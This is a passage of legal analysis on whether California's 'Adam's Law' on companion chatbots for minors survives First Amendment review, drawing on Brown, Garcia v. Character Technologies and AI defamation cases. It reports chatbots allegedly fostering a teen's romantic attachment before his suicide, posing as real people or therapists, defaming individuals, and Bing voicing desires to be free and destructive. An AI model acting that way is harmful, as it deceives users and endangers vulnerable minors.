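California argued that video games are interactive in a way books are not, because a player takes part in the violence and decides how it turns out. Scalia considered this a difference of degree. He replied that children had been choosing the plots of their books since at least 1969, when *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* let readers decide which page to turn to next. He also quoted Judge Richard Posner, who had written in an earlier video game case that all good literature is interactive because it draws readers in and makes them identify with the characters.

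He qualified this in a footnote, writing that playing a violent game is "of course" different in kind from reading a violent book, but that the difference does not make the game any less expressive. The majority therefore held that interactivity does not remove constitutional protection. Whether an interactive medium can do more harm than a passive one remained a question of evidence, and California's evidence was weak.

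Because the law restricted protected speech based on its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny. California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Instead, it asked the Court to accept the Legislature's prediction that such a link existed, as the Court had accepted Congress's predictions when it upheld a rule requiring cable systems to carry local stations. Scalia refused because the cable rule was content-neutral and faced only intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state loses if its proof is ambiguous.

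California relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Most of it showed only correlation, and the measured effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effects were about as large as those of violent television. He also testified that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played a Sonic the Hedgehog game rated for everyone, or looked at a picture of a gun.

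Anderson's testimony created a second problem for California. If cartoons had the same effect as violent games, the state needed a reason to restrict only the games. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and thought this was enough to defeat it, because a law that covers only part of a problem may really be aimed at a disfavored speaker or viewpoint. The exception for relatives further weakened California's case. It let a child have a supposedly dangerous game if an aunt or uncle approved, and no one had to check that the adult was really an aunt or uncle.

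California also defended the law as a way to help parents, but it covered too much for that purpose, because many of the children who could not buy violent games had parents who did not object to the games. Scalia wrote that the law supported some parents' wishes, but that its whole effect was to support what the state thought parents "ought to want".

Scalia doubted that a state may help parents by punishing a seller for conveying protected speech to a child merely because the parents might disapprove. Even if it may, he wrote, the video game industry's age ratings already helped parents. The Federal Trade Commission had reported in 2009 that the industry did better than the movie and music industries at keeping mature products from children. About 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy a game rated M, for players 17 and over, but Scalia did not think the state had a compelling interest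 in closing a gap that small. For comparison, he cited a study in which about 18 percent of retailers sold alcohol to underage customers.

A footnote in Scalia's opinion is important for Adam's Law. He accepted that a state can perhaps enforce parents' decisions, for example by requiring a concert promoter to turn away teenagers whose parents have told the promoter to exclude them. But he denied that a state can require parental consent before minors hear or say anything. A state with that power could make it a crime to admit a 17-year-old to a political rally or a church without a parent's written permission. He wrote that such laws impose "governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto".

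### The other four Justices

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. A law must make clear what it prohibits, and the Constitution requires more precision in laws that regulate speech. Obscenity statutes give fair warning partly because they start with a narrow class of "hard core" material. California's law started with depictions of killing and maiming, which are common in mainstream entertainment, so retailers had to rely on words like "deviant" and "morbid" to identify the restricted games. Alito saw no generally accepted standard for how much violence is suitable for minors. He also objected that the law treated young children and 17-year-olds alike.

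A challenger could use both points against Adam's Law. The clause on excessive praise is open to the same objection as the word "deviant". The chapter also draws few distinctions between younger and older minors, apart from the memory rule and parents' power to shut off access.

The rest of Alito's opinion helps California. He thought the majority was wrong to assume that a new technology is basically the same as something familiar, and to dismiss legislators who may understand its effects better than judges do. He compared someone reading the murder scene in *Crime and Punishment* with a video game player whose avatar has the player's own face and who decides whether to kill, mimes lifting the ax and hears it land. He wrote that for most people the two experiences "will not be the same". Even the game developers' association, which wanted the law struck down, had told the Court that games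 are "far more concretely interactive" than literature. Alito expressed no view on whether a better-drafted law would survive.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds, arguing that the founding generation gave parents nearly complete authority over their children, including over what they read. He cited Puritan family law, John Locke's advice on education, and letters in which Thomas Jefferson set his daughter's daily schedule and asked which books she was reading. Thomas concluded that the founders' idea of free speech gave nobody a right to address children while bypassing their parents. He also cited a brief from Common Sense Media, which later sponsored AB 1064. No other Justice joined him, and Scalia replied that Thomas had cited no case in support.

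Thomas's theory would support the parental defaults in Adam's Law. It offers less support for the rules on the fourteen behaviors, because a company must guard against simulated romance even when a parent has approved the teenager's use and so has not been bypassed. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that the Court is moving toward a narrower, history-based view of free speech, and cites the 2025 decision on age checks for pornography sites. If that is right, Thomas's dissent may carry more weight than in 2011, but lower courts must still follow Scalia's opinion.

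Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law under his own, more flexible version of strict scrutiny, in which a court considers whether the harm to speech is out of proportion to the benefit. He thought the burden on speech was modest because minors could get any game they wanted with a parent's help. Against that burden he weighed long-term studies, laboratory experiments, brain imaging, and statements from medical and psychological associations that interactive violence may be worse for children than the passive kind. He listed research for and against in two appendices and admitted that he could not say definitively which side was right. He saw that uncertainty as a reason to defer to the Legislature, while Scalia concluded from it that California had not met its burden of proof.

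Breyer also thought the result made little sense. After Brown, a state may stop a 13-year-old from buying a magazine with a picture of a nude woman, but not from buying a game in which he ties up a woman, tortures her and kills her. Scalia's distinction between an adjusted category and a new one explains this result but doesn't make it more appealing. The distinction is still the law, and it is the main reason California cannot defend the rule against flattery simply by showing that flattery is worse for children than a nude photograph.

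### How Adam's Law compares

Both laws come from California, protect people under 18 and deal with an interactive medium. They differ in most other respects.

| Feature | 2005 video game law | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| What a minor loses | The ability to buy or rent certain games | Certain kinds of reply, and use beyond the default time limits |
| What brings a product under the law | Violent content in the game | The chatbot's capacity to act as a companion |
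| When the speech is complete | Before the sale | During the conversation |
| What parents can do | Buy the game for the child | Change four defaults through a linked account, but not waive the fourteen behaviors |
| Required notice | An "18" label on the package | A notice that the minor is interacting with AI |
| Largest civil penalty | $1,000 | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

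The differences in the fine and the label matter less than the others. The majority's reasoning did not depend on the size of the fine. Scalia did not analyze the label separately, so Brown is of little use in arguments about the AI notice.

California will stress that the law in Brown kept minors from buying whole works, while Adam's Law lets them use a chatbot and regulates how it behaves. Scalia's majority opinion does not depend on this difference. He applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech for its content, and he wrote that it "makes no difference" whether a state regulates the creation, distribution or consumption of speech. He also did not count it in California's favor that minors could still play any game a parent had bought. A rule that forbids only some of a chatbot's replies is therefore still open to challenge, assuming that the replies are protected speech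 and that the rule regulates speech rather than conduct.

The Court's reasoning depends on the fact that the 2005 law restricted games by content and did not cover, for example, chess or racing games. The Court did not decide whether California could limit minors to two hours a day of any video game. Brown therefore helps FIRE against the time limits in Adam's Law only if a court first finds them content-based.

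The federal GUARD Act is closer in severity to the 2005 law at issue in Brown. Jung wrote in Techdirt that the act would prohibit minors from using chatbots that produce "new expressive content" in response to open-ended prompts. This prohibition is broader than the 2005 law, which left most games on sale to minors.

The majority's reasoning depends heavily on what parents can do, and its effect varies across the parts of Adam's Law. The two-hour default resembles the arrangement Scalia criticized in his footnote, since the state chooses the limit, applies it to children whose parents never asked for one, and lets parents lift it. California could answer that the minors in his examples could hear nothing without permission, whereas the default allows two hours a day. It could add that the linked account fixes a defect in the 2005 law, under which anyone could falsely claim to be a child's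 relative.

Parents' power to shut off access for a child under 16 is easier to defend because it enforces a decision that a parent has actually made, like the instruction to the concert promoter. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, parents cannot waive the rules on the fourteen behaviors, so Scalia could not have objected that those rules let an aunt hand over the dangerous material. But California also cannot defend them as a way of helping parents decide. It has to show that the replies themselves cause enough harm to justify overriding a parent who does not mind them.

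Breyer would probably have accepted the defaults. He wrote that a default rule that parents can change is not fatally underinclusive when the state is both protecting children and supporting their parents. His view lost in 2011, but some judges have since been more receptive to laws of this kind. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a dispute over the state's law restricting minors on social media. In a post collected in Techdirt's *Parental consent*, Mike Masnick criticized the judges for relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated. The ruling does not bind federal courts in California, but California can cite it.

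**Prewritten games and generated replies.** A video game developer writes the game before anyone buys it, including branches a player may never see, while a chatbot generates its replies during the conversation, in response to what one minor has just typed. In *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that because chatbots are interactive and personalized, lawmakers can adopt content-neutral measures such as parental controls and age verification.

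Brown does not rule that out, since the majority was not reviewing a content-neutral law. But it does make personalization a weak justification for a content-based law. Scalia counted the player's interaction with the game among the features that make games expressive, and a conversation is more interactive than a game. FIRE has the better reading of the opinion on this point, although the Sugarcane Island comparison is weaker for chatbots than it was for games, because that book's author wrote every page a child could turn to.

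One part of the majority's reasoning depends on having a finished work. Scalia thought parents could manage without the law because reviewers rated each game before it went on sale. A reviewer can play through a game's worst scenes before rating it, but nobody can read a chatbot's replies in advance. A chatbot's rating could only estimate how the system tends to behave, and the next update might make it outdated. A challenger who proposes ratings as the less restrictive alternative would need to explain how they would work for chatbots.

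In *Brown*, California argued that children would imitate the violence they acted out on the screen. Adam's Law responds to a different concern, that minors will trust a chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection". The law's exemption for video games also distinguishes depicted characters from apparent confidants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition that Adam's Law borrows from SB 243 leaves out game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health and self-harm. For example, a shopkeeper in a fantasy game who talks only about swords is exempt, but one who can counsel a depressed player may not be.

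Scalia's rule against new categories of unprotected speech applies even when the speaker seems to be a friend. California would still need to show a tradition of restricting this type of speech or satisfy strict scrutiny. That tradition might be easier to find here than in Brown. Adults have always told children violent stories, but the law has placed more limits on what a stranger may say to a particular child in private. Thomas cited a California statute that makes it a crime to lure a minor away from a parent. That history might give some support to the clause on hiding chatbot use or getting around parental controls, but almost none to the clause on excessive praise, because no comparable law forbids adults to praise children excessively.

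The majority's underinclusiveness argument depends much more on this difference. Scalia could compare violent games with Bugs Bunny because California's own expert had found similar effects from both. A companion chatbot, unlike a cartoon, can tell a particular 13-year-old that it understands her better than her friends do, or ask her to come back tonight. California could therefore explain why it regulates companion chatbots but not books and television, if it has evidence that such replies do real harm.

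That explanation is least convincing for role-play. A 16-year-old who writes a romantic adventure with a chatbot may know that the suitor is fictional. In that situation the chatbot is much closer to a video game character than to a confidant, but the clause on simulated romance has no exception for fiction.

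## Whether chatbot replies are protected speech

FIRE's first two premises are that chatbot replies are protected speech and that minors have a right to receive them. Brown does little to help FIRE unless both are true. If replies are not speech, restricting them is ordinary product regulation, and California would need only a rational basis for doing so. Courts had given no definitive guidance by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, and litigants were still arguing the point that October.

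### Who would hold the right

The chatbot itself would not have free speech rights. Judge Anne Conway wrote in a footnote to her 2025 ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida case over a teenager's death, that a chatbot "is not a person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. FIRE (2025) answered in its brief that no party in any case it knew of had claimed such rights for an AI system. An older case helps explain why the footnote settles so little. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. As Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*, that ruling denied rights to the cat but left open whether a person who wanted to hear the cat had a claim.

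The First Amendment rights at stake could belong to the developer who shapes the model, the user who writes a prompt, or the user who reads the reply. The writer and the reader are usually the same person, but the law protects writing and reading for different reasons, and one claim can succeed where the other fails.

In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF, described the many decisions developers make about what a chatbot will say. A company selects the training text and often pays people to label it. It writes a specification of what the model should and should not say, hires reviewers to grade draft answers, and may add standing instructions that apply before a user types anything. The groups compared the company to the cable operators in Turner, who had speech rights in their choice of channels even though they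 did not control every program. The claim to speech rights is strongest when a company has taken a position on the subject of the rule. For example, if a company tells its chatbot how to answer a child who asks whether it is conscious, the company has made an editorial decision about the subject that clause vii of Adam's Law regulates. The claim is much weaker for a sentence that nobody at the company expected or wanted.

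A user who asks for a poem about trees, or for a polite note asking a neighbor to turn down the music, is using the chatbot as a writing tool. In Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach (2010), a case about tattooing, the Ninth Circuit refused to separate the process of creating expression from the finished work. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California. FIRE cites Anderson to support protecting AI output in general, but the case fits best when the user is making something. If a lonely 13-year-old types "do you like me?", the chatbot's answer is hardly her own expression, even though her question is.

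Even if a chatbot has no speech rights of its own, its users may have a right to read its replies. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Justice William Brennan, in a concurrence, saw no need to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the material, because the Americans who wanted it had rights of their own. *AI + 1A*, a TechFreedom paper (Barthold, 2026), bases its main argument for protecting AI output on the same right of readers to take in information and judge it for themselves, wherever it comes from.

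Of the three claims, the reader's is the best for FIRE because it does not require proof of who wrote the reply. Its weakness comes from Virginia State Board of Pharmacy (1976), which struck down a ban on advertising drug prices. The Court recognized the consumer's interest in the information but also said that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." The pharmacists were willing speakers, and so was the foreign government in Lamont. A judge could hold that the right to receive speech requires a human speaker, even one without rights, and that a language model's reply has none. FIRE's natural answer is that the developer is the willing speaker, so the reader's claim may depend partly on the developer's.

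### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The America First Policy Institute says he talked with chatbots posing as licensed therapists and as characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone in his room and quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. He allegedly fell in love with a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the series. He died by suicide in February 2024, soon after a last exchange with that chatbot.

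His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired key engineers. Her claims included negligence, a defective product, failure to warn and deceptive marketing.

In January 2025 the company asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, excerpted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the suit to failed suits over music, movies, television and video games, and argued that the relief Garcia wanted would restrict "the public's right to receive protected speech." It also likened its chatbots to computer-controlled video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

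The company relied on its users' rights and did not claim that the replies were its own speech. A post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests a reason. If a company calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's words in one case, a plaintiff may quote that claim against it in the next, such as a defamation suit. The post adds that the company gave up some of its strongest First Amendment arguments by making this choice, and that it is uncomfortable to celebrate a listener's right when the listener was a boy who allegedly became addicted to the replies he received.

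On May 21, 2025, Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, including their right to receive speech. But she said she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot), and that they had likened chatbots to video games without showing how the two were similar. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that raised doubts about AI and human expression.

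Most of Garcia's claims therefore went forward. Conway dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

Conway declined to decide, on the arguments before her, whether the chatbot's outputs were protected speech, and she could have reached either answer later in the case. Some accounts overstate this ruling. Akin Gump's title says that the court denied free speech rights to a chatbot, although nobody had requested such rights for it. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarized the decision as establishing that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

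A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case ends. An exception allows an earlier appeal on a disputed and controlling question of law if the answer could substantially speed up the case, but the trial judge must first certify the question. Character Technologies asked Conway to do so, and on June 23, 2025, FIRE and the two digital rights groups filed briefs in support.

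FIRE worried that the first court to consider a new technology often sets the rule for everyone. Its example was Zeran v. America Online (1997), an early appeals court decision that gave websites broad immunity for their users' posts. Hundreds of courts followed it. The worry is reasonable, but Zeran actually decided the question before it, and no appeals court had reviewed Conway's order when the parties settled in January 2026.

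The order has very little authority as precedent. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and this one declined to decide the question for now. A judge hearing a challenge to Adam's Law could adopt Conway's reasoning or ignore it. FIRE could also cite the order in its own favor, because Conway's clearest holding on free speech was that a chatbot company may raise its users' rights, as an operator suing California would want to do.

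### The cases since Garcia

Two days before Conway ruled, a Georgia judge decided Walters v. OpenAI as an ordinary defamation case. According to *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024), the case began when a ChatGPT user researching a lawsuit that involved a gun rights group received a reply suggesting that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from the group. Walters sued in June 2023, and the court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024.

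In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Dobson Santiago's summary of the decision, ChatGPT's reply had no defamatory meaning, Walters could prove neither negligence nor actual malice, and he could recover no damages. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The Supreme Court requires public figures to prove actual malice because of the First Amendment, so applying that requirement to ChatGPT seems to assume that the reply was speech.

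FIRE argues from this that if chatbot output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. The argument is hard to answer as a matter of ordinary language, since a false statement about a person is a clear case of speech. It is weaker as a matter of precedent, because Cason never decided the constitutional question and an assumption in one trial court's opinion doesn't bind another court.

The next defamation ruling also left the issue open. On July 24, 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed against Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias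 against him into the model. If he proved that, the argument that nobody intends what a chatbot says would fail in his case, because the replies would express a human purpose.

FIRE also cites Kohls v. Bonta (2024), in which a federal court in California blocked a state law on deceptive AI-generated election material. The case shows that people keep their speech rights when they use AI to make and publish something. It is less relevant to a private conversation in which only the chatbot produced the disputed words.

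The lawsuits against OpenAI could produce a clearer ruling. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's 2026 order includes the case that Adam Raine's parents brought. If the losing side appealed a First Amendment ruling, the appellate decision could become precedent for California's state courts, though federal judges would still interpret the federal Constitution for themselves.

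A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that by October 2026 the parties were also disputing free speech, and that she told the court OpenAI could not use the First Amendment as a defense.

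That same month, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. More suits mean more chances for a ruling on the speech question, but they may end without one, as Walters and Garcia did.

### Does a human have to intend the words?

The main argument against protection is that no person chooses the particular words of a reply, so it can look like a message without anyone having meant to send one. Columbia Journalism Review's columnist cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which describes a language model as stitching together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning."

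The legal version of this argument draws on cases about symbolic conduct, such as flag burning, in which courts ask whether the person meant to convey a message and whether onlookers would probably understand it. If a judge applied this test to a chatbot's reply, the developer might fail the first part because nobody at the company meant to convey that message.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) gave judges a reason to take the argument seriously. Moody concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for the lower courts to redo their analysis of the facial challenges. Justice Elena Kagan also explained in the majority opinion that a company engages in expression when it compiles and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

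Barrett agreed, but wondered about automation. An algorithm that deletes posts supporting a certain position carries out a person's choice. But suppose the owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, tell it to remove "hateful" content, and leave a language model to work out what counts as hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being would then have made an expressive choice, but said only that the constitutional analysis might differ.

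The America First Policy Institute combines Barrett's doubts with a footnote in the majority opinion, in which the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online." The institute argues that chatbots mainly respond to prompts, so they work more like tools than speakers and may have weaker protection. It compares a chatbot to an interactive search engine.

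This argument reads too much into Moody. In the footnote, the Court declined to address feeds that give users whatever they seem to want, without applying any content standards of the company's own. The companies behind the leading chatbots have written standards, and their chatbots refuse some requests because of them. Barrett was writing only for herself, about a tool that removes other people's posts, and someone reading a chatbot's reply hasn't had a post removed. The search engine comparison doesn't help much either, since a federal court in New York held in 2014 that the First Amendment protected the search results of the Chinese company Baidu.

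Still, FIRE's brief was too quick to treat Barrett's remarks as musings. A few months after FIRE filed it, the Ninth Circuit drew on them in a ruling about personalized feeds, so a federal judge in California cannot dismiss them as easily as FIRE did. Barthold lists that ruling among the decisions he thinks mistaken.

Supporters of protection have two replies to the argument about intent. The first is that human choices earlier in the process are enough for protection. FIRE relies on Hurley (1995), where the Supreme Court held that the organizers of a Boston parade could exclude a group whose message they did not want, even though they had no single message themselves. The Court added that a narrow test of intent would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. Barthold also cites Pollock, who could not have known exactly where the paint would land, and adds the example of a library,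 where nobody knows every view on the shelves.

Neither example quite matches a chatbot. Pollock saw each canvas before he showed it, and a person wrote every book in the library, but a developer normally doesn't see a reply before the user does. The examples show that an expressive work can contain much that nobody planned, but not how much human choice such a work needs.

The other reply, from Dobson Santiago, is that a court should ask whether the words carried meaning for the person who received them. That is much easier to answer than whether the machine spoke. He adds that a test based on what the machine is would require new litigation with every release. This seems the better reply, and it also explains why the flag-burning test fits badly. Courts use that test to decide whether wordless conduct communicates anything, and they rarely need it for written words.

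The reader's theory reaches too far. Many products produce words, and companies already use free speech arguments to attack ordinary consumer protection rules. Dobson Santiago writes that if every regulation of a chatbot's output had to pass heightened scrutiny, Garcia and every plaintiff after her would lose. He would therefore leave a product's functional design outside the First Amendment, though he concedes that a chatbot's design and content are often the same thing.

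The two digital rights groups wrote that calling the replies speech does not decide how strictly a court should review a law, and does not rule out liability. But AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says that full protection would probably defeat most injury suits unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Both positions can be right, because a family's injury suit may fit none of the exceptions to First Amendment protection, while the state would at least get the chance to justify the restrictions in a statute like Adam's Law. Even Barthold accepts that a state might be able to stop a chatbot from trying to persuade a minor to commit suicide, though he doubts that it could stop one from agreeing too much.

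### Four hard cases

The case for protection is strongest for replies like a good answer to a 16-year-old who asks a chatbot why the Weimar Republic collapsed. If protection requires a human who intended those words, the answer has none, although the same text in an encyclopedia would be fully protected. That is an odd result, because the student learns the same thing from both. On the reader's theory, the answer is protected, and the developer also has a fair claim to protection if it trained the model to give accurate, balanced history.

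Character.AI lets users write characters for other people to talk to, so a role-played reply may reflect the imagination of someone who is neither the developer nor the user in the conversation. FIRE compares the Daenerys chatbot to interactive fan fiction, or to talking with an impersonator in costume. The comparison works for the character's personality and backstory, which a person invented, but less well for the individual lines, which that person never sees. Even so, a jealous, lovesick prince whom a teenager invented for other teenagers involves more human expression than the history answer does. The argument about intent is therefore weaker for the romantic role-play that worries legislators than for homework help, which does not worry them.

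Even if the First Amendment protects a chatbot character, it would not protect every statement the character makes. Garcia alleged that some Character.AI chatbots told users they were real people, and that others had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist." California could call that deception if users believed it. Goldman's blog describes it as closer to gameplay. A court would have to decide what a reasonable user understood, and a reasonable 13-year-old may understand less than an adult.

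Unforeseen replies are the hardest case for the developer's claim. The problem dates to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA. He wrote all its rules but could not have known everything it would say, because it often repeated the user's own words. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it had secret desires to be free and to do destructive things. The Center for Democracy & Technology and EFF explain this as the journalist's own expression, since his prompts had led the chatbot to play along without his realizing it. The reply astonished him, though, and it makes little sense to say that he expressed something he neither meant nor recognized. Microsoft had no better claim to having meant it. But the journalist plainly wanted to read what the chatbot had written, and so did many of his readers.

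This matters for Adam's Law because operators do not want their chatbots to encourage self-harm, and they say so in their own policies. A company could hardly tell a judge that such a reply was its editorial message. The developer's claim is therefore weakest for the replies that the state has the most reason to regulate. FIRE would have to rely on the minor's right to receive the reply, which is an unattractive argument to make about self-harm. Companies have a more credible claim to expression in a chatbot's warmth and praise, because they do choose how friendly it sounds.

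If chatbot replies are not speech, nothing obvious in the First Amendment stops a state from ordering every chatbot to avoid discussing immigration enforcement. FIRE gives a similar example, a government that makes AI systems erase the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War, from a student's research. The digital rights groups imagine a law that forbids chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex couples. Almost nobody would accept a rule that allowed these orders, and this is the best reason to doubt that a court will put chatbot output entirely outside the First Amendment.

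A defender of Adam's Law could answer that such orders violate the rights of the people using the chatbot. That would be correct, but it accepts the theory that users' rights protect chatbot replies, which would then also apply to California's rules on flattery and romance. The America First Policy Institute stops short of denying all protection. It advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, and California's list of fourteen behaviors does not meet that standard.

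A court will probably accept FIRE's first premise in some form, at least for replies that convey information, ideas or fiction. It may instead avoid the question by assuming the replies are speech and asking whether the law is still constitutional. Judges often do this when deciding the first question would not change the outcome.

### Whether minors have the same right

Most of the cases on the right to receive information involved adults. An exception is Board of Education v. Pico (1982), in which students challenged a school board's removal of books from school libraries. Four Justices, one short of a majority, said that the students had a right to receive ideas. Brown itself is better authority for FIRE because the majority treated access to games as the children's own First Amendment interest.

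Barthold quotes Judge Richard Posner, who explained that interest in an earlier video game case. People can vote at eighteen, so they need to form political views from uncensored speech before then, or their minds will be "a blank" when they first vote. This reasoning supports a teenager's right to ask a chatbot about elections, religion or war. It is less relevant to a chatbot calling her its soulmate, though Brown protects entertainment as well as politics, and a court could not easily protect one conversation and exclude the other on Posner's reasoning alone.

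The America First Policy Institute doubts that children have a right to use chatbots at all. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Supreme Court stressed that people use social media to debate with their neighbors and petition their representatives. The institute argues that a chatbot is no more a public square "than a child's diary." But a law limiting what a child could write in a diary would raise a serious First Amendment problem, and the right to receive information has never depended on a public square. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Court upheld that right for a man watching films alone at home, although it also relied on the privacy of the home.

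The institute also relies on parents' traditional authority, as Thomas did in his Brown dissent. But that authority doesn't rule out a child's right against the state when the parent doesn't object.

Even a full right would not guarantee a minor access to any particular chatbot. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company that excludes teenagers for business reasons violates nobody's constitutional rights. The situation is different if the company excludes them because it fears liability under a state law. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because the law applied whether or not he knew what was in it. Booksellers would have stocked only books they had inspected, leaving the public with less to read. Operators could make the same argument about Adam's Law, since they cannot inspect every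 reply in advance. California would answer that its law requires only reasonable measures, whereas Smith faced punishment for a book whose contents he might not have known.

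## Whether the law regulates speech or product design

Even if chatbot replies are speech that minors have a right to receive, FIRE must also establish its third premise, that Adam's Law restricts access to those replies because of their content or medium. California will answer that minors may still use chatbots and that the law only sets safety standards for a product. That answer works for only some of the law's duties.

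### Minors may still use chatbots

Edward Davila, the federal judge in San Jose hearing the challenges to SB 976, has accepted a similar answer about social media. That 2024 California law keeps companies from giving minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. MediaPost's *Big Tech v. California Social Media Recommendations* reports that he left those limits in place in his first ruling, noting that "users may still access all posts by searching through the social media platforms." Adam's Law arguably leaves minors just as free to seek out information. A 14-year-old may ask a chatbot about war, religion or puberty, and when the two hours run out may turn to another company's chatbot, a search engine or a book.

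The First Amendment also covers laws that make speech harder without forbidding it. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax didn't depend on what they printed. In City of Ladue v. Gilleo (1994), it struck down a Missouri suburb's ban on most yard signs, which had stopped Margaret Gilleo from protesting the Gulf War on her own lawn. The city pointed out that she could still write letters, hand out flyers or make phone calls, but the Court thought none of these was an adequate substitute for a sign at her own house. A two-hour default restricts much less than Ladue's ban did, but the case shows that a law can violate the First Amendment even when it leaves people other ways to speak.

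The comparison with searching is also weak for chatbots. A teenager can search for a video that a feed doesn't recommend because the video already exists, but a chatbot's reply doesn't exist until the chatbot generates it. If an operator trains its chatbot never to play a lovesick prince for a minor, the minor cannot find those replies by searching. A time limit goes further by interrupting the minor's own writing.

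California has a stronger case when a duty affects speech only incidentally. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was responding to conduct unrelated to books. The Court distinguished the Minnesota tax, which applied specifically to the press. California therefore has to show that a duty concerns something other than the conversation, which is much easier for push notifications than for flattery.

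### Sorting the duties

A rule is not content-based merely because someone must read the speech to apply it. Austin, Texas, regulated signs advertising something located elsewhere more strictly than signs about something on the premises. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Supreme Court held that this distinction was content-neutral because an inspector had to read each sign only to find out where the advertised thing was. But a rule can be content-based if it uses the speech's purpose as a stand-in for its topic or message.

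The table sorts the main duties on that basis, assuming that chatbot replies are speech.

| Duty | Does it depend on what the chatbot says? | How much protected speech does it reach? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent encouragement of self-harm (clause i) | Yes | Some, beyond direct urging | Content-based |
| Prevent obscene and sexual abuse material (iii, iv) | Yes | Little | Content-based, but mostly aimed at unprotected speech |
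| Prevent simulated romance, claims of a special bond, encouraged reliance and excessive flattery (x to xiii) | Yes | A great deal | Content-based |
| Prevent claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion (vii) | Yes | Fiction and opinion, but not commercial deception | Content-based, with a consumer protection defense |
| Limit sessions to one hour and daily use to two | No | Every subject equally | Content-neutral, unless the law's coverage depends on topic |
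| Turn off memory and push notifications | No | Some, indirectly | Content-neutral, with a fair argument that memory is product design |
| Limit targeted advertising | Only on whether the message is an ad | Truthful advertising | Regulation of commercial speech and data |

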